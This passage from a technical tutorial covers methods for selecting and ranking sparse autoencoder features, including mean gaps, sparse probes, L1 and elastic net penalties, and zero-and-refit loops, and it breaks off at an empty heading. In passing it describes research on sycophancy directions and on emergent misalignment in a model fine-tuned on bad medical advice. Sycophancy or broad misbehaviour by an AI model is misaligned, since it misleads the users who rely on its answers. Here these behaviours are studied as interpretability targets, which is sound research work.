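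Cosines also need a baseline. In a space of 768 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, and the largest of 16,000 random cosines would be around 0.15. Real activations spread unevenly across their dimensions, so chance values can be higher. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) searched SAE dictionaries for the decoder direction closest to each of its own directions and checked whether that SAE feature fired on the same token. In the three examples with the lowest cosines, 0.08 to 0.10, the SAE feature did not fire. In one example with a cosine of 0.44, it was the most active feature on the token. A moderate cosine can point to the right feature, though these are only a few examples.

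### Reading refusal and misalignment directions

In *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors*, a post on an online research forum, both approaches found the same features. The experimenters studied refusal in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini. They derived the refusal direction from the difference between the model's original weights and those of a version edited to stop refusing, rather than from group means. They then used gradient pursuit to find a few SAE features whose decoder directions add up to roughly that direction. This method picks features one at a time, each to account for what the earlier ones leave unexplained. When limited to two features, it chose two that the experimenters could connect with refusal from the texts that activate them. One of the two fires mostly on apologies.

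Subtracting the average SAE codes of harmless texts from those of harmful texts ranked the same two features highest. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on how the features were selected, because one calculation started from weights and the other from texts. However, the evidence covers only one behaviour in one model, and that behaviour may be unusually easy to isolate.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, gave a less clear result. Here the experimenters did use activation differences between answers that agreed with the user and answers that did not. Gradient pursuit found three features. One fired on answers, some of them incorrect, one on repeated phrases, and one after the model had picked an option in a multiple-choice question. The repeated-phrase feature fired most strongly on the correct option for 56.1% of the questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice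 exam on which the model itself scores 68.8%. The sycophancy features were much worse at picking out correct answers on TruthfulQA, another question set. The examples behind the direction were multiple-choice answers, so v probably contained much that related to answering such questions rather than to sycophancy. In Google's Gemma models, the experimenters found no small set of features that reproduced the effect of the sycophancy direction.

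The two groups can also be two versions of one model on the same prompts. Researchers have used this comparison to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad behaviour in one narrow area starts to behave badly in others. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on bad medical advice, averaged each model's activations at the last token before its answer, and subtracted the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's. They then ranked 131,072 decoder directions by their cosine with this difference and inspected the top 200. These included a feature that fires on prompts asking the assistant to play an evil character and another that fires on descriptions of psychological manipulation.

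In their control experiment, training the original model on good medical advice strengthened many of the same features, though less. A ranking that compares only the model trained on bad advice with the original therefore mixes the effect of the bad advice with the effect of further training. The choice of low group matters here as much as the choice of score, because subtracting the average of the model trained on good advice would separate the two effects better.

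### High and low are not mirror images

SAE features usually can't be negative, so the low list shouldn't be read as the high list with its signs reversed. Tjuatja and Neubig chose a non-negative SAE because they wanted features to be additive, so that each one either adds something to the reconstruction or is absent.

A low value of the metric can therefore show up in two ways. A feature may fire on low examples, as C does on prompts about obscure places. This gives a negative gap, and the analyst can read the texts the feature fires on and describe what they share. Or the low examples may lack something that the high ones have. Prompt L4 activates none of A, B or C. Only the formatting feature fires on it, so a list of its active features would not explain why the model does badly there.

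The absence of a sparse feature is usually weak evidence. Suppose again that a feature fires on 10% of high prompts and never on low ones, and that the groups are equally large. A prompt on which it fires is certainly high, but when it doesn't fire, the chance that the prompt is high falls only from 50% to 47%. A hundred such features, each marking a different kind of easy question, could fill the high list and leave the low list empty. Low values may still be predictable when the low list is short, because the low prompts may be those on which none of the high features fires.

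An inactive feature also gives the analyst no texts to read during annotation. If the analyst suspects that an absence matters, it helps to read low examples that otherwise resemble the high ones and look for what is missing.

### Dictionaries with signed features

Some pairs of concepts look like opposite ends of one scale. An ordinary SAE needs two features for such a pair, with roughly opposite decoder directions. The SAE variant in *AbsTopK* can represent both concepts with one feature because it allows negative scores. An ordinary top-k SAE keeps the k largest scores, while AbsTopK keeps the k scores farthest from zero, along with their signs. If a token's scores are 5, 1, −4 and 2 and k is 2, top-k keeps 5 and 2, and AbsTopK keeps 5 and −4.

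The paper illustrates the effect with pairs of sentences that differ in a single word, "man" or "woman". One feature is positive on "man" and negative on "woman". If high examples mention men more often and low examples mention women more often, both differences push this feature's mean gap in the same direction, so one entry in the ranking could represent both ends.

The paper also compares its features with difference-in-means directions, which require labelled examples of both ends, for steering models towards safer answers. Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a multiple of a direction to its activations. In all four settings (two layers each of Qwen3 4B and Gemma 2 2B), the safety scores with AbsTopK and difference in means were within one point of each other. A single signed feature may therefore work about as well as a labelled direction, but the man/woman feature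 is one chosen example, so we can't tell from it how many features in the dictionary have a meaningful opposite end.

The difference in means can also miss a relationship when features are signed. If a feature is +2 on half the high examples, −2 on the other half and 0 on all low examples, its mean gap is zero. This could happen with a feature that is positive for one gender and negative for the other, if the model did better on any text that specifies a person's gender. An ordinary SAE would have a separate feature for each end, and both would have a gap of +1.

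Liu and Han avoid this cancellation in a different kind of dictionary. They use independent component analysis (ICA), an older statistical method that looks for directions along which the data depart most from a bell curve. A direction that responds strongly to a few tokens and hardly at all to the rest departs from it a lot. Each direction, or component, gives a signed score s. Before ranking the components, Liu and Han split every score into two non-negative parts:

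f⁺ = max(s, 0) and f⁻ = max(−s, 0)

The ranking then treats the parts as separate features, each with its own group means. In the case above, f⁺ and f⁻ would both get a gap of +1. The procedure comes from SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs. To find features for world news, for example, SAEBench averages each feature over the tokens of each article, then compares the averages for world-news articles with those for all other articles.

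Liu and Han also label the two sides of each component separately, because the sign that ICA gives to a direction is arbitrary and the two sides can respond to unrelated things. They drew 150 components at random from three small language models and annotated the side of each with the strongest response. The annotators were highly confident in 127 of the labels. For each of these, a second expert wrote new sentences that should or should not activate the component if the label was right. The results supported 121 labels and partly supported the other six. Most components therefore seem to have at least one side that a person can describe. Liu and Han didn't check how often the other side also has a clear meaning, or how often the two sides have opposite meanings.

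ICA finds at most as many components as the activation has coordinates. Activations in GPT-2 Small, one of the three models, have 768 coordinates, so there are at most 1,536 sides to rank, two per component. A typical SAE has 16,000 or more features, so ICA leaves far fewer candidates to search, but it can also represent fewer narrow concepts. An analyst could use ICA for a quick first look at a layer before choosing an SAE.

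### What a feature-by-feature ranking misses

Each of these scores is calculated from one feature alone. In the example, B has the second-best scaled gap on the high list. But B fires only on prompts where A also fires, and every prompt on which A fires is high, so once we know A's value, B's value doesn't help us predict whether a prompt is high. A and B rank next to each other because they separate the groups for the same reason.

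In a large dictionary, reviewing features with similar activations can take up much of the analyst's time. If each relevant concept has five such features, a list of fifty features covers only ten concepts and omits the rest. Ranking by decoder cosine makes the problem worse, because features that point in nearly the same direction have nearly the same cosine with v.

Changing how the dictionary is trained can reduce the duplication. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replace the encoder with a separate search for the best sparse code of each activation. They warn that several features can still converge on similar directions during training, so they add a penalty for features that are active on the same input and have very similar decoder directions. An analyst who has downloaded a trained SAE can instead group the listed features by how strongly their values correlate, and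 annotate one feature from each group first. Features A and B have a correlation of about 0.75 across the eight prompts, so a cut-off of 0.7 would group them but 0.8 would not.

Grouping removes repetition from the list, but it can't add features that the ranking left out, such as those that show no difference in means and help predict the property only in combination with others. Finding them requires a model that uses several features at once.

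## Choosing a small set of features with a sparse probe

A sparse probe is a linear model with only a few nonzero weights. Fitting one involves comparing sets of features, so a feature is selected only if it improves on what the others already predict. Limiting the probe to k features also keeps the list short enough to read.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* brought this method to language models, using individual neurons instead of SAE features. It studied seven models of the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers labelled text for more than 100 properties, such as whether a passage is in French or whether a named person is a politician, and measured how well a few neurons from a single layer could predict each one. If one neuron predicts a property well, the researcher can start by examining that neuron. If accuracy keeps rising as the probe uses more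 neurons, the layer probably spreads the information over many of them. For example, probes with few neurons did poorly at telling true factual statements from false ones, and accuracy kept rising until about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% in the best layer. Some metrics may therefore have no small set of features that predicts them well.

### The best set of k features

The most direct way to state the problem is

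minimize Σ_i loss_i, with at most k nonzero weights

For high and low groups, the usual loss on one example is the log loss, −ln(q), where q is the probability the probe assigns to the correct group. A fifty-fifty guess has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, so guessing on all eight prompts of the small example gives a total loss of about 5.55.

With only four features, we can try every set. Suppose there is no limit on the size of the weights. Feature A fires on H1, H2 and H3 and on no low prompt, so a large positive weight brings the loss on those three prompts as close to zero as we like. The other five prompts all have A = 0, so a probe on A alone gives them the same probability of being high. One of the five is high, so the best probability is 1/5 and the loss is −ln(1/5) − 4 ln(4/5) = 2.50. We can find the losses for the other sets the same way, except for those containing D, which need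 a numerical fit.

| Features in the probe | Total log loss |
|---|---|
| None | 5.55 |
| D | 4.56 |
| B | 3.82 |
| A | 2.50 |
| C | 2.50 |
| A and B | 2.50 |
| A and D | 2.25 |
| C and D | 2.08 |
| B and C | 1.91 |
| A and C | 1.39 |
| A, C and D | 0 |

With one feature, A and C tie. With two, the best pair is A and C, with a positive weight on A and a negative one on C. Only H4 and L4 remain unseparated, because neither feature fires on them. Adding B to A doesn't help, because B fires only where A does. With three features, the probe adds D with a negative weight, which separates H4 from L4 because D is 8 on H4 and 9 on L4.

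### Searching a real dictionary

A dictionary of 16,000 features has 128 million pairs and about 9 billion billion sets of five, which is too many to try. Finding the best set is NP-hard in general, meaning no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Researchers either search efficiently among a few candidates or accept a set that may not be the best.

The clever search uses cutting planes. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, applies it to SAE features of an image generator and writes out the objective:

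Σ_i c_i max(0, 1 − y_i(w · z_i + b)) + (1/2ρ) Σ_j w_j², with at most k nonzero weights

Here y_i is +1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one, and c_i gives the two groups equal influence. The first term is the hinge loss, which is zero when an example is on the correct side of the decision boundary by a large enough margin. The second term keeps the weights small.

The program starts by fitting the model on only some set of k features. The solution also gives a lower bound on the objective for every other set, called a cut. A second program uses all the cuts collected so far to find the set with the lowest bound. The first program then fits the model on that set and adds a new cut. The search ends when the lowest bound equals the best objective value found, because no other set can do better.

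This guarantee covers only the neurons included in the search, and only if the search finishes. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* searched only the 50 neurons with the largest mean gaps, which leaves 537 million sets of eight. It also stopped each search after 60 seconds, and searches with larger values of k often reached that limit. A completed search finds the best set for the training data, which may not be the best set for new data.

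Thresholding is faster. Standard iterative hard thresholding takes a small step that lowers the loss, sets all but the k largest weights to zero, and repeats. A feature that drops out can come back. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, used a simpler version on an image classifier. Halfway through training a probe to recognize snakes, they kept the k largest weights, fixed the rest at zero and continued training. This takes hardly longer than fitting an ordinary probe, but the choice of features depends entirely on which weights are largest at the halfway point.

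Adaptive thresholding, another method from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, shrinks the set gradually. In Baker's implementation, it starts with the 64 features with the largest mean gaps, fits a probe, and keeps the 32 with the largest absolute weights. It refits the probe before each further cut, to 16, 12, 10, 8 and so on down to 1, so the weights can adjust as features are removed. One run produces a set of each size on the schedule. But a removed feature can't return, so the final pair may not be the best pair.

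*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* compared several ways of selecting neurons. For each one, the researchers fitted a new logistic regression probe to the selected neurons and measured its F1 score on test data. F1 combines precision (the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of positive examples that the probe finds).

| Selection method | F1, k = 1 | F1, k = 3 | F1, k = 8 | Seconds |
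|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.863 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Largest weights in an L1-penalized probe | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Cutting planes | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

For choosing a single neuron, the mean difference works as well as any other method. With three or more neurons, methods that fit them jointly do slightly better, as expected if some neurons with large mean differences carry the same information. The gain is small, at most 1.6 points for eight neurons, but may be larger in an SAE dictionary with many near-duplicate features. Eight random neurons score 0.755, so a fairly good score is only weak evidence that the chosen neurons are more informative than others.

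The extra seconds also matter less when computing the activations takes a lot of compute. In Baker's experiments, selecting features for one concept took about 27.8 trillion operations with adaptive thresholding and 27.9 trillion with cutting planes. Both totals include the shared steps of generating the images and running the SAE.

### Penalizing the weights

The most common approach replaces the limit on the number of features with a penalty on the size of the weights, known as the L1 penalty:

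(1/n) Σ_i loss_i + λ Σ_j |w_j|

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, use this objective with the log loss to tell AI-written text from human text. If the metric is a number m_i, the analyst can use the squared error instead:

(1/2n) Σ_i (m_i − w · z_i − b)² + λ Σ_j |w_j|

This version is called the lasso. It applies to the probe's weights the same kind of penalty that the original SAEs apply to feature values. A larger λ gives fewer nonzero weights, but the analyst can't directly set how many there are. The advantage is that the problem is convex, so a standard solver can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

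The penalty produces exact zeros because of how the solver updates a weight. If u_j is the weight after an ordinary step of size η that lowers the loss, the new weight is

w_j = sign(u_j) × max(|u_j| − ηλ, 0)

Every weight moves towards zero by the same amount, and any weight smaller than that amount in magnitude becomes zero. This is called soft thresholding. *AbsTopK* derives SAE encoders from the same mathematics. Restricting soft thresholding to nonnegative values gives the encoder of the original SAEs, while penalizing the number of active features gives the JumpReLU encoder.

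A short calculation connects the L1 penalty with the mean gap. Suppose that all the weights are zero and the intercept b matches the share p of examples in the high group. Raising the weight of feature j slightly then lowers the average log loss at a rate of

p(1 − p) g_j

where g_j is the feature's mean gap. If g_j is negative, lowering the weight helps instead. The penalty grows at rate λ in both directions, so a feature is worth including only if p(1 − p)|g_j| is larger than λ. As the analyst lowers λ from a high value, the first feature to enter is therefore the one with the largest mean gap. Mean gaps and L1 probes can disagree only about the features that follow.

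In the small example, with every feature z-scored, A and C both have gaps of size 1.55, so they enter together when λ falls below 0.25 × 1.55, or 0.39. Between there and about 0.017, the probe uses only A and C. B's weight stays at zero because A has already reduced the loss on H1 and H2, and adding B would reduce the loss by less than it would increase the penalty. Below 0.017, D enters with a negative weight.

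### Correlated features and the elastic net

The L1 penalty handles near-duplicate features badly. Suppose two features always have equal values. The prediction depends only on the sum of their weights, and so does the penalty if neither weight is negative. Weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) therefore give the same objective, and which weights are returned depends on details of the solver. If the two features differ slightly, the one that fits the sample a little better often gets all the weight, and changing a few prompts could reverse the choice. An analyst who sees only the chosen feature may overestimate its importance.

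The elastic net adds a penalty on the squared weights:

λ [ α Σ_j |w_j| + ((1 − α)/2) Σ_j w_j² ]

The elastic net penalty is the L1 penalty when α = 1, and when α = 0 it shrinks weights but sets none to zero. Its squared term is smaller when weight is split between features, since 0.5² + 0.5² is half of 1², so two identical features get equal weights. In the small example with α = 0.5, B gets a positive weight once A's weight on the z-scored scale passes 0.34. The analyst then sees both features for well-known people, although B adds almost nothing to the predictions.

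Adaptive thresholding also uses the elastic net, and Baker gives the schedule. With 64 features left, the penalty mix is 10% L1 and 90% L2. The L1 share rises to about 61% with 10 features and 90% with one, while the overall penalty gets stronger. Correlated features can therefore share weight early on, but the penalty later tends to keep only some of them.

An L1 penalty or a hard limit on the number of features seems the better starting point for choosing fifty features to annotate, because it leaves out most redundant features. The elastic net is more useful when the analyst wants to see all the features related to a concept.

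### The usual pipeline

Most applications combine the two kinds of selection:

1. Rank the features by mean gap and keep a few dozen to a few thousand.
2. Put the remaining features on the same scale, usually by dividing each by its standard deviation.
3. Fit an L1-penalized logistic regression for a range of values of λ.
4. Choose λ by cross-validation and refit on all the training data.
5. Put features with positive weights on the high list and those with negative weights on the low list, with the largest weights first.

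Ranking features by mean gap first makes the fitting much faster, but it can discard a feature that has no gap of its own and helps only in combination. Scaling matters because the penalty depends on the size of the weight. Feature C fires at half the strength of feature A, so on the raw scale it needs twice the weight for the same effect and gets twice the penalty. Subtracting the mean is unnecessary if the probe has an unpenalized intercept, and skipping this step preserves the zeros in the table, which saves memory when most entries are zero.

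Cross-validation splits the training data into, say, five parts. For each value of λ, the analyst fits the probe on four parts, scores it on the fifth, repeats this until every part has been held out once, and averages the scores. Trying 20 values of λ takes 100 fits. The analyst has to redo the ranking and scaling in each round, using only the four training parts, so that the held-out part doesn't influence which features are available.

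The λ with the best average score often keeps more features than a person wants to read. Baker instead uses the smallest number of features k, up to 64, whose probe reaches 95% of the held-out accuracy of a probe on every feature. A binary search finds this k in a few fits, as long as accuracy doesn't fall as k grows. The analyst can lower the 95% threshold to get a shorter list with a less accurate probe.

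### Sparse probing as a benchmark

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs with a simpler procedure. It ranks the features by mean difference, takes the top k (1, 2 or 5), and fits a logistic regression to those alone. It does this for 35 yes/no tasks, such as recognizing a profession from a biography or a programming language from code, with 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples each. A high score at k = 1 suggests that the SAE has isolated the concept in one feature.

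This procedure fits the weights jointly but still picks the features one at a time. In the small example with k = 2, ranking by raw gap would select D and A, which give a loss of 2.25, while A and C give a loss of 1.39. Scaling the features first would fix this case, but the procedure could still select two features that carry the same information.

The benchmark now has a second version, which has 113 tasks and fits L1-penalized probes, choosing the penalty by cross-validation. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran each version five times on one SAE, changing only the random seed. At k = 1, the standard deviation of the accuracy was 0.9 percentage points for the original version and 0.1 for the new one. At k = 5, it was 0.3 and 0.2. The tasks changed along with the fitting method, so the L1 penalty may explain only part of the reduction.

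In a smaller set of tasks, Chanin also found that a trained SAE reached 85.8% accuracy with five features, while an SAE with random weights, adjusted to have about as many active features, reached 74.4%. A few features can therefore predict well even when training has given them no meaning. Shuffling the trained SAE's decoder directions left the accuracy at 85.7%, because the probe uses only the encoder's output. The probe's weight on a feature therefore contains no information about what that feature adds to the reconstructed activation.

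### Ranking features by persistence

In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) use the pipeline to generate hypotheses about text. One of their datasets contains public comments at Californian council meetings, labelled civil or uncivil, and they look for aspects of a comment that correlate with civility. They take features from three language models, with dictionaries of 16,000 or 131,000 features. After filtering out noisy features, they z-score the rest, rank them by absolute mean gap, and keep the top 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256. They fit an L1-penalized logistic regression to each of these five sets, choosing the penalty by cross-validation.

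They rank the features by absolute weight within each fit and take each feature's median rank across the fits, which they call persistence. They don't rely on the weights from any one fit because the L1 penalty biases them toward zero and they change with the number of candidates. Suppose one feature ranks 2nd, 3rd, 2nd, 4th and 3rd in five fits, while another ranks 1st, 1st, 9th, 15th and 40th. Their medians are 3 and 9, so the first feature places higher even though the second had the largest absolute weight in two fits. The second feature probably looked important only until better candidates were added.

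Persistence is a quick check on whether a feature's rank depends on an arbitrary choice of pool size. It tests little else, because all the fits use the same texts, and a feature that predicts the label by chance in those texts can be very persistent. Features ranked lower by mean gap also enter fewer fits. A feature ranked 100th can appear only with 128 or 256 candidates, so its final position depends on just two fits. The ranking uses the absolute values of the gaps and weights, so the analyst has to check their signs to separate features that predict high values from those that predict low ones.

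The researchers then choose by hand from the persistent features, using existing descriptions to find those that clearly relate to the label. This suits their purpose of picking promising hypotheses for experiments. But the final list also depends partly on what they found plausible, and they could discard an unexpected feature that does predict the label.

### Selecting only features that have good descriptions

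Dugan and colleagues filter features for interpretability before fitting an L1 probe. Their detector combines SAE features from four layers of Gemma 2 2B, using each feature's maximum activation over the document. They test each feature's description by having a language model use it to predict how strongly the feature fires on 50 documents. They keep only features whose predicted and actual activations have a rank correlation of at least 0.7.

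How much the filter lowered the AUC depended on the SAE. On test texts unlike the training data, the AUC fell from 0.942 to 0.882 for downloaded SAEs, but only from 0.959 to 0.953 for the same SAEs after further training on text from the detection task. If the score falls a lot, some of the predictive information is in features that nobody has described well, and these may be worth examining.

The features that contribute most to the detector's score for a document also give a short explanation of that prediction. A feature's contribution is its value multiplied by its weight. Ranking features by contribution can differ from ranking them by weight, because a feature with a large weight contributes nothing to a document on which it doesn't fire.

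### Why weights and mean gaps disagree

A mean gap compares all high examples with all low ones. A probe weight applies to examples on which the other chosen features have equal values. In a linear regression with two features, all variables standardized and no penalty, the difference is easy to calculate. If r₁ and r₂ are the features' correlations with the metric and ρ is their correlation with each other, the first weight is

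w₁ = (r₁ − ρ r₂) / (1 − ρ²)

If the features are uncorrelated, each feature's weight equals its correlation with the metric. If r₁ = 0.3, r₂ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.7, the first feature's weight is −0.10 and the second's is +0.57. Both features correlate positively with the metric, but the first has a negative weight because its correlation is weaker than we would expect from its overlap with the second. A feature that is uncorrelated with the metric can also get a negative weight, as when a probe uses text length to correct a feature that mixes length with difficulty.

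Feature D's sign changes for the same reason. Its mean gap is +2.0, but the gap comes entirely from H1, H2 and H3, where D averages 12 and A already fires. On H4, D is 8, below the low group's average of 9. Once the probe uses A and C, it only has H4 and L4 left to separate, and D is lower on H4. An analyst who read only the weights would therefore put D on the low list, even though its mean gap would put it at the top of the high list.

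Neither placement deserves much trust, because D's negative weight depends on two prompts, H4 and L4. Without H4, feature A alone separates the other seven prompts, and without L4, feature C alone does, so the probe doesn't need D in either case. When there are thousands of features, one of them will nearly always happen to separate the last few training examples, so the penalty shouldn't be too weak.

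Printing each feature's mean gap next to its weight shows whether their signs agree. If they do, the feature can go on the corresponding list. If they differ, the feature may be correcting for another one, and the analyst should read examples on which the other chosen features have similar values before calling it a predictor.

Another safeguard is to test every selected feature by itself. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) fitted a logistic regression with the penalty tuned by three-fold cross-validation and took the top 500 features by positive weight. The researchers then went through the features one by one on validation data, treating a feature as "on" when its rescaled value passed a threshold. They kept a feature only if its F1 score was clearly better than the score from labelling every sequence positive, which is

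2π / (1 + π)

where π is the share of positive sequences. If a fifth of the sequences are positive, the baseline is 0.33. This check removes features that have a positive weight only because they correct others, though some of those may be useful in the full probe.

Precision and recall also help describe the remaining features. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* suggests that high precision with low recall may mean that a neuron represents something narrower than the label, such as French nouns instead of French. Low precision with high recall may mean that it represents something broader, or several unrelated concepts. In the small example, A has 100% precision and 75% recall for the high group, which is consistent with a feature for one kind of easy question.

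A zero weight is easy to misread, because a feature can predict high accuracy and still get one. B fires only on high prompts, but its weight is zero because it adds too little to A and C to justify the penalty. If A were missing from the dictionary, the best pair would be B and C, and B would be on the high list. To find all the features that go with high accuracy, an analyst therefore has to fit the probe again without the features already chosen.

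## Refitting the probe after zeroing the features already found

The zero-and-refit loop finds features that a sparse probe leaves out because they add little to the ones it already uses. The analyst fits a sparse probe, sets the columns of its chosen features to zero in the table of recorded values, and fits a new probe to the remaining columns.

### The loop and its stopping rule

Before the first round, the analyst splits the examples into training, validation and test data and puts the features on the same scale. Each round then has five steps:

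1. Fit a sparse probe to the training data, using only the columns not yet set to zero.
2. Score it on the validation data, and do the same for probes fitted to shuffled labels. Stop if the real labels do no better.
3. Record each chosen feature, the sign of its weight, its mean gap and the other features in the probe.
4. Annotate the chosen features.
5. Set their columns to zero and return to step 1.

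In the small example, the best pair of features is A and C. With both columns at zero, the old probe gives every prompt a 50% chance of being high, and the log loss returns to 5.55, the same as guessing. A new probe can use B, which lowers the loss to 3.82. D would lower it only to 4.56, so B enters next. With an L1 penalty, B now enters as soon as λ falls below 0.29. When A was available, B's weight at that λ was zero.

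Eight prompts are too few to test the stopping rule, because B fires on only two of them, and 30 of the 70 ways to divide the eight into equal groups put both in the same group. With 100 high and 100 low validation examples, a probe with no predictive value reaches an AUC of 0.57 about one time in twenty. With 1,000 of each, it reaches 0.52 equally often. The loop therefore ends when the data can no longer show an effect, and the dictionary may still contain related features. Each round also uses the validation data again, so the test data should stay untouched until the loop has ended.

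The penalty determines how many features each round yields. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) calls the right number of features per concept an open problem, and a poorly chosen penalty can select far too many. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) fitted one L1 probe to 32,768 features and got about 1,400 nonzero weights. At five minutes per feature, annotating them would take almost 120 hours. Fixing the number of features, k, at about ten keeps each round small enough to read. An analyst who uses a penalty instead has to choose λ again in each round, because the remaining features have smaller gaps and the old λ may select none of them.

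No published study appears to have run exactly this loop on SAE features. Support for it comes from the mathematics of sparse probes, evidence that dictionaries contain several features for one concept, and experiments that repeatedly remove directions from activations.

### Complements and substitutes

Increasing k, the number of features the probe can use, also lengthens the list, but it finds different features than zeroing and refitting does. In the example, going from two features to three adds D, which complements A and C. B only repeats part of what A predicts, so it would not be useful at any larger k while A is in the probe.

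Baker also notes that the best sets for different values of k need not be nested, so an analyst who raises k can lose features as well as gain them. For example, a feature in the best set of five may be missing from the best set of six. The loop, by contrast, never finds the same feature in two rounds, and it keeps features from earlier rounds on the list.

Refitting the probe without zeroing the features already found isn't enough to reveal substitutes. Adaptive thresholding and the persistence ranking of Feldman and colleagues both refit the probe several times, but they keep the strongest features in every fit, so a substitute B would get little or no weight while A is still in the fit.

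D also shows why the record should list the other features in the probe. D has a negative weight when A and C are also in the probe. If the first round stops at two features and the second takes B, D is the only feature left in the third round, and its weight is positive. D would therefore go on the low list or the high list depending on when it entered the probe.

### Effects on mean gaps and on the difference-in-means direction

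Zeroing the features already found doesn't change the order of the remaining features in a ranking by mean gap, because each feature's gap depends only on its own column. An analyst who ranks by mean gap can therefore read further down the original list.

The feature with the largest z-scored gap enters an L1 probe first, so a loop that selects one feature per round reproduces the z-scored ranking exactly. The results differ only when each round fits several features together. The first round then covers several kinds of example with little repetition, and a later round can pick up features that have no gap of their own but correct another feature in the probe.

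The difference-in-means direction v does change if the analyst removes a feature from the recorded activations instead of from the table. Subtracting feature j's contribution gives x′ = x − z_j d_j for each example. Averaging over the two groups then gives

v′ = v − g_j d_j

and the score of any other decoder direction becomes

d_i · v′ = d_i · v − g_j (d_i · d_j)

The earlier example was a feature that never fires but scores 0.8 because a neighbour has a gap of 1. Refitting lowers its score to 0.8 − 1 × 0.8 = 0, which removes the false candidate. A feature with its own gap keeps the part of its score that comes from that gap. Refitting is therefore more useful for rankings by decoder direction than for rankings by mean gap.

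The analyst shouldn't run x′ back through the encoder to get new feature values. That would shift feature i's pre-activation by −z_j (w_i · d_j), so some features would switch on or off only because their encoder directions overlap with d_j.

### Why a dictionary holds several features for one concept

Some features can stand in for each other because the things they represent appear in the same documents, as hospital names and drug names do. Other substitutes come from the way SAEs divide up concepts.

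A larger dictionary often has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature, which researchers call feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites a feature for base64 text (a way of writing data as characters) that became three in a larger SAE, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. The paper also describes how concepts can combine. With three colours and three shapes, a small SAE needs six features, two of them active on a blue square. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. If the metric depends on blueness, one feature predicts it in the small dictionary and three do in the large one, each covering a third of the blue examples.

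Split features usually fire on different examples, so raising k is enough to find them. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used this to test for splits among features that identify a token's first letter, counting a split whenever one more feature raised the probe's F1 by more than 0.03. For the letter L, one feature responded to lowercase "l" and another to uppercase "L", and the probe did much better with both than with either alone. The loop is needed for split features only when k was too small to include them all in the first round.

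The same 2024 experiments showed feature absorption, in which a general feature doesn't fire on some examples because a narrower feature represents the general property instead. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, one feature identified tokens starting with S with an F1 of 0.81, but it didn't fire on "short", where a feature for that word fired instead. The "short" feature's decoder direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for the letter S, about a fifth of the general feature's cosine. But the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

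Absorption happens because of the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length one, and an activation is their sum. Two separate features reconstruct it with values of 1 each, which add up to 2 in the L1 penalty. One feature pointing midway between them reconstructs the same activation with a value of √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty is smaller. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs.

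Absorption leaves predictive information in many narrow features, which a probe can easily miss. Suppose a feature for a single word fires on 1% of the high examples and on no low ones. At the start of a round, it can enter an L1 probe only if λ is below about 0.035, compared with 0.39 for feature A in the example. Zeroing the general feature barely changes this threshold, because the general feature already didn't fire on that word. Lowering λ is the better way to find such features.

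Feature hedging has the opposite cause, a dictionary with too few features. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single feature on artificial data containing two concepts, where the second appeared only alongside the first. The feature should have represented only the first concept, but it also picked up the second, with a cosine about a quarter as large as its cosine with the first, because mixing the two lowered the reconstruction error. When the concepts tended not to appear together, the feature picked up the second with a negative sign.

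In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much stronger in dictionaries of about 4,000 features or fewer, but it still occurred at 65,536, the largest size tested. In one case, the researchers added one feature to an SAE of 8,192 features and continued training, and the new feature responded to style sheets in web pages. The existing feature that changed most along the new feature's direction responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use to link style sheets, so it had probably been representing part of the missing concept.

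Hedging would produce a long tail of weak predictors. After the loop has zeroed the clear features for a concept, features for related concepts can still carry a trace of it, and might even appear on the opposite list if the trace is negative.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) evaluated more than 600 SAEs. Among pairs of features with closely aligned decoder directions, 21.5% fired at largely separate positions, so a probe could gain from having both. In 15.3%, one feature's positions lay largely within the other's, as with B and A. The rest fell between these two cases. Near-duplicate directions were more common among the features that account for the largest share of total activation. A ranking by raw mean gap favours these features, since they tend to have large values.

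The number of rounds before the loop stops depends on the dictionary as well as the model. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) found that, with one family of SAEs, removing a single-word feature could destroy the model's prediction of that word. With another family trained on the same model, a replacement appeared almost at once. Ten productive rounds therefore do not necessarily correspond to ten separate mechanisms in the model.

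### Annotating the selected features

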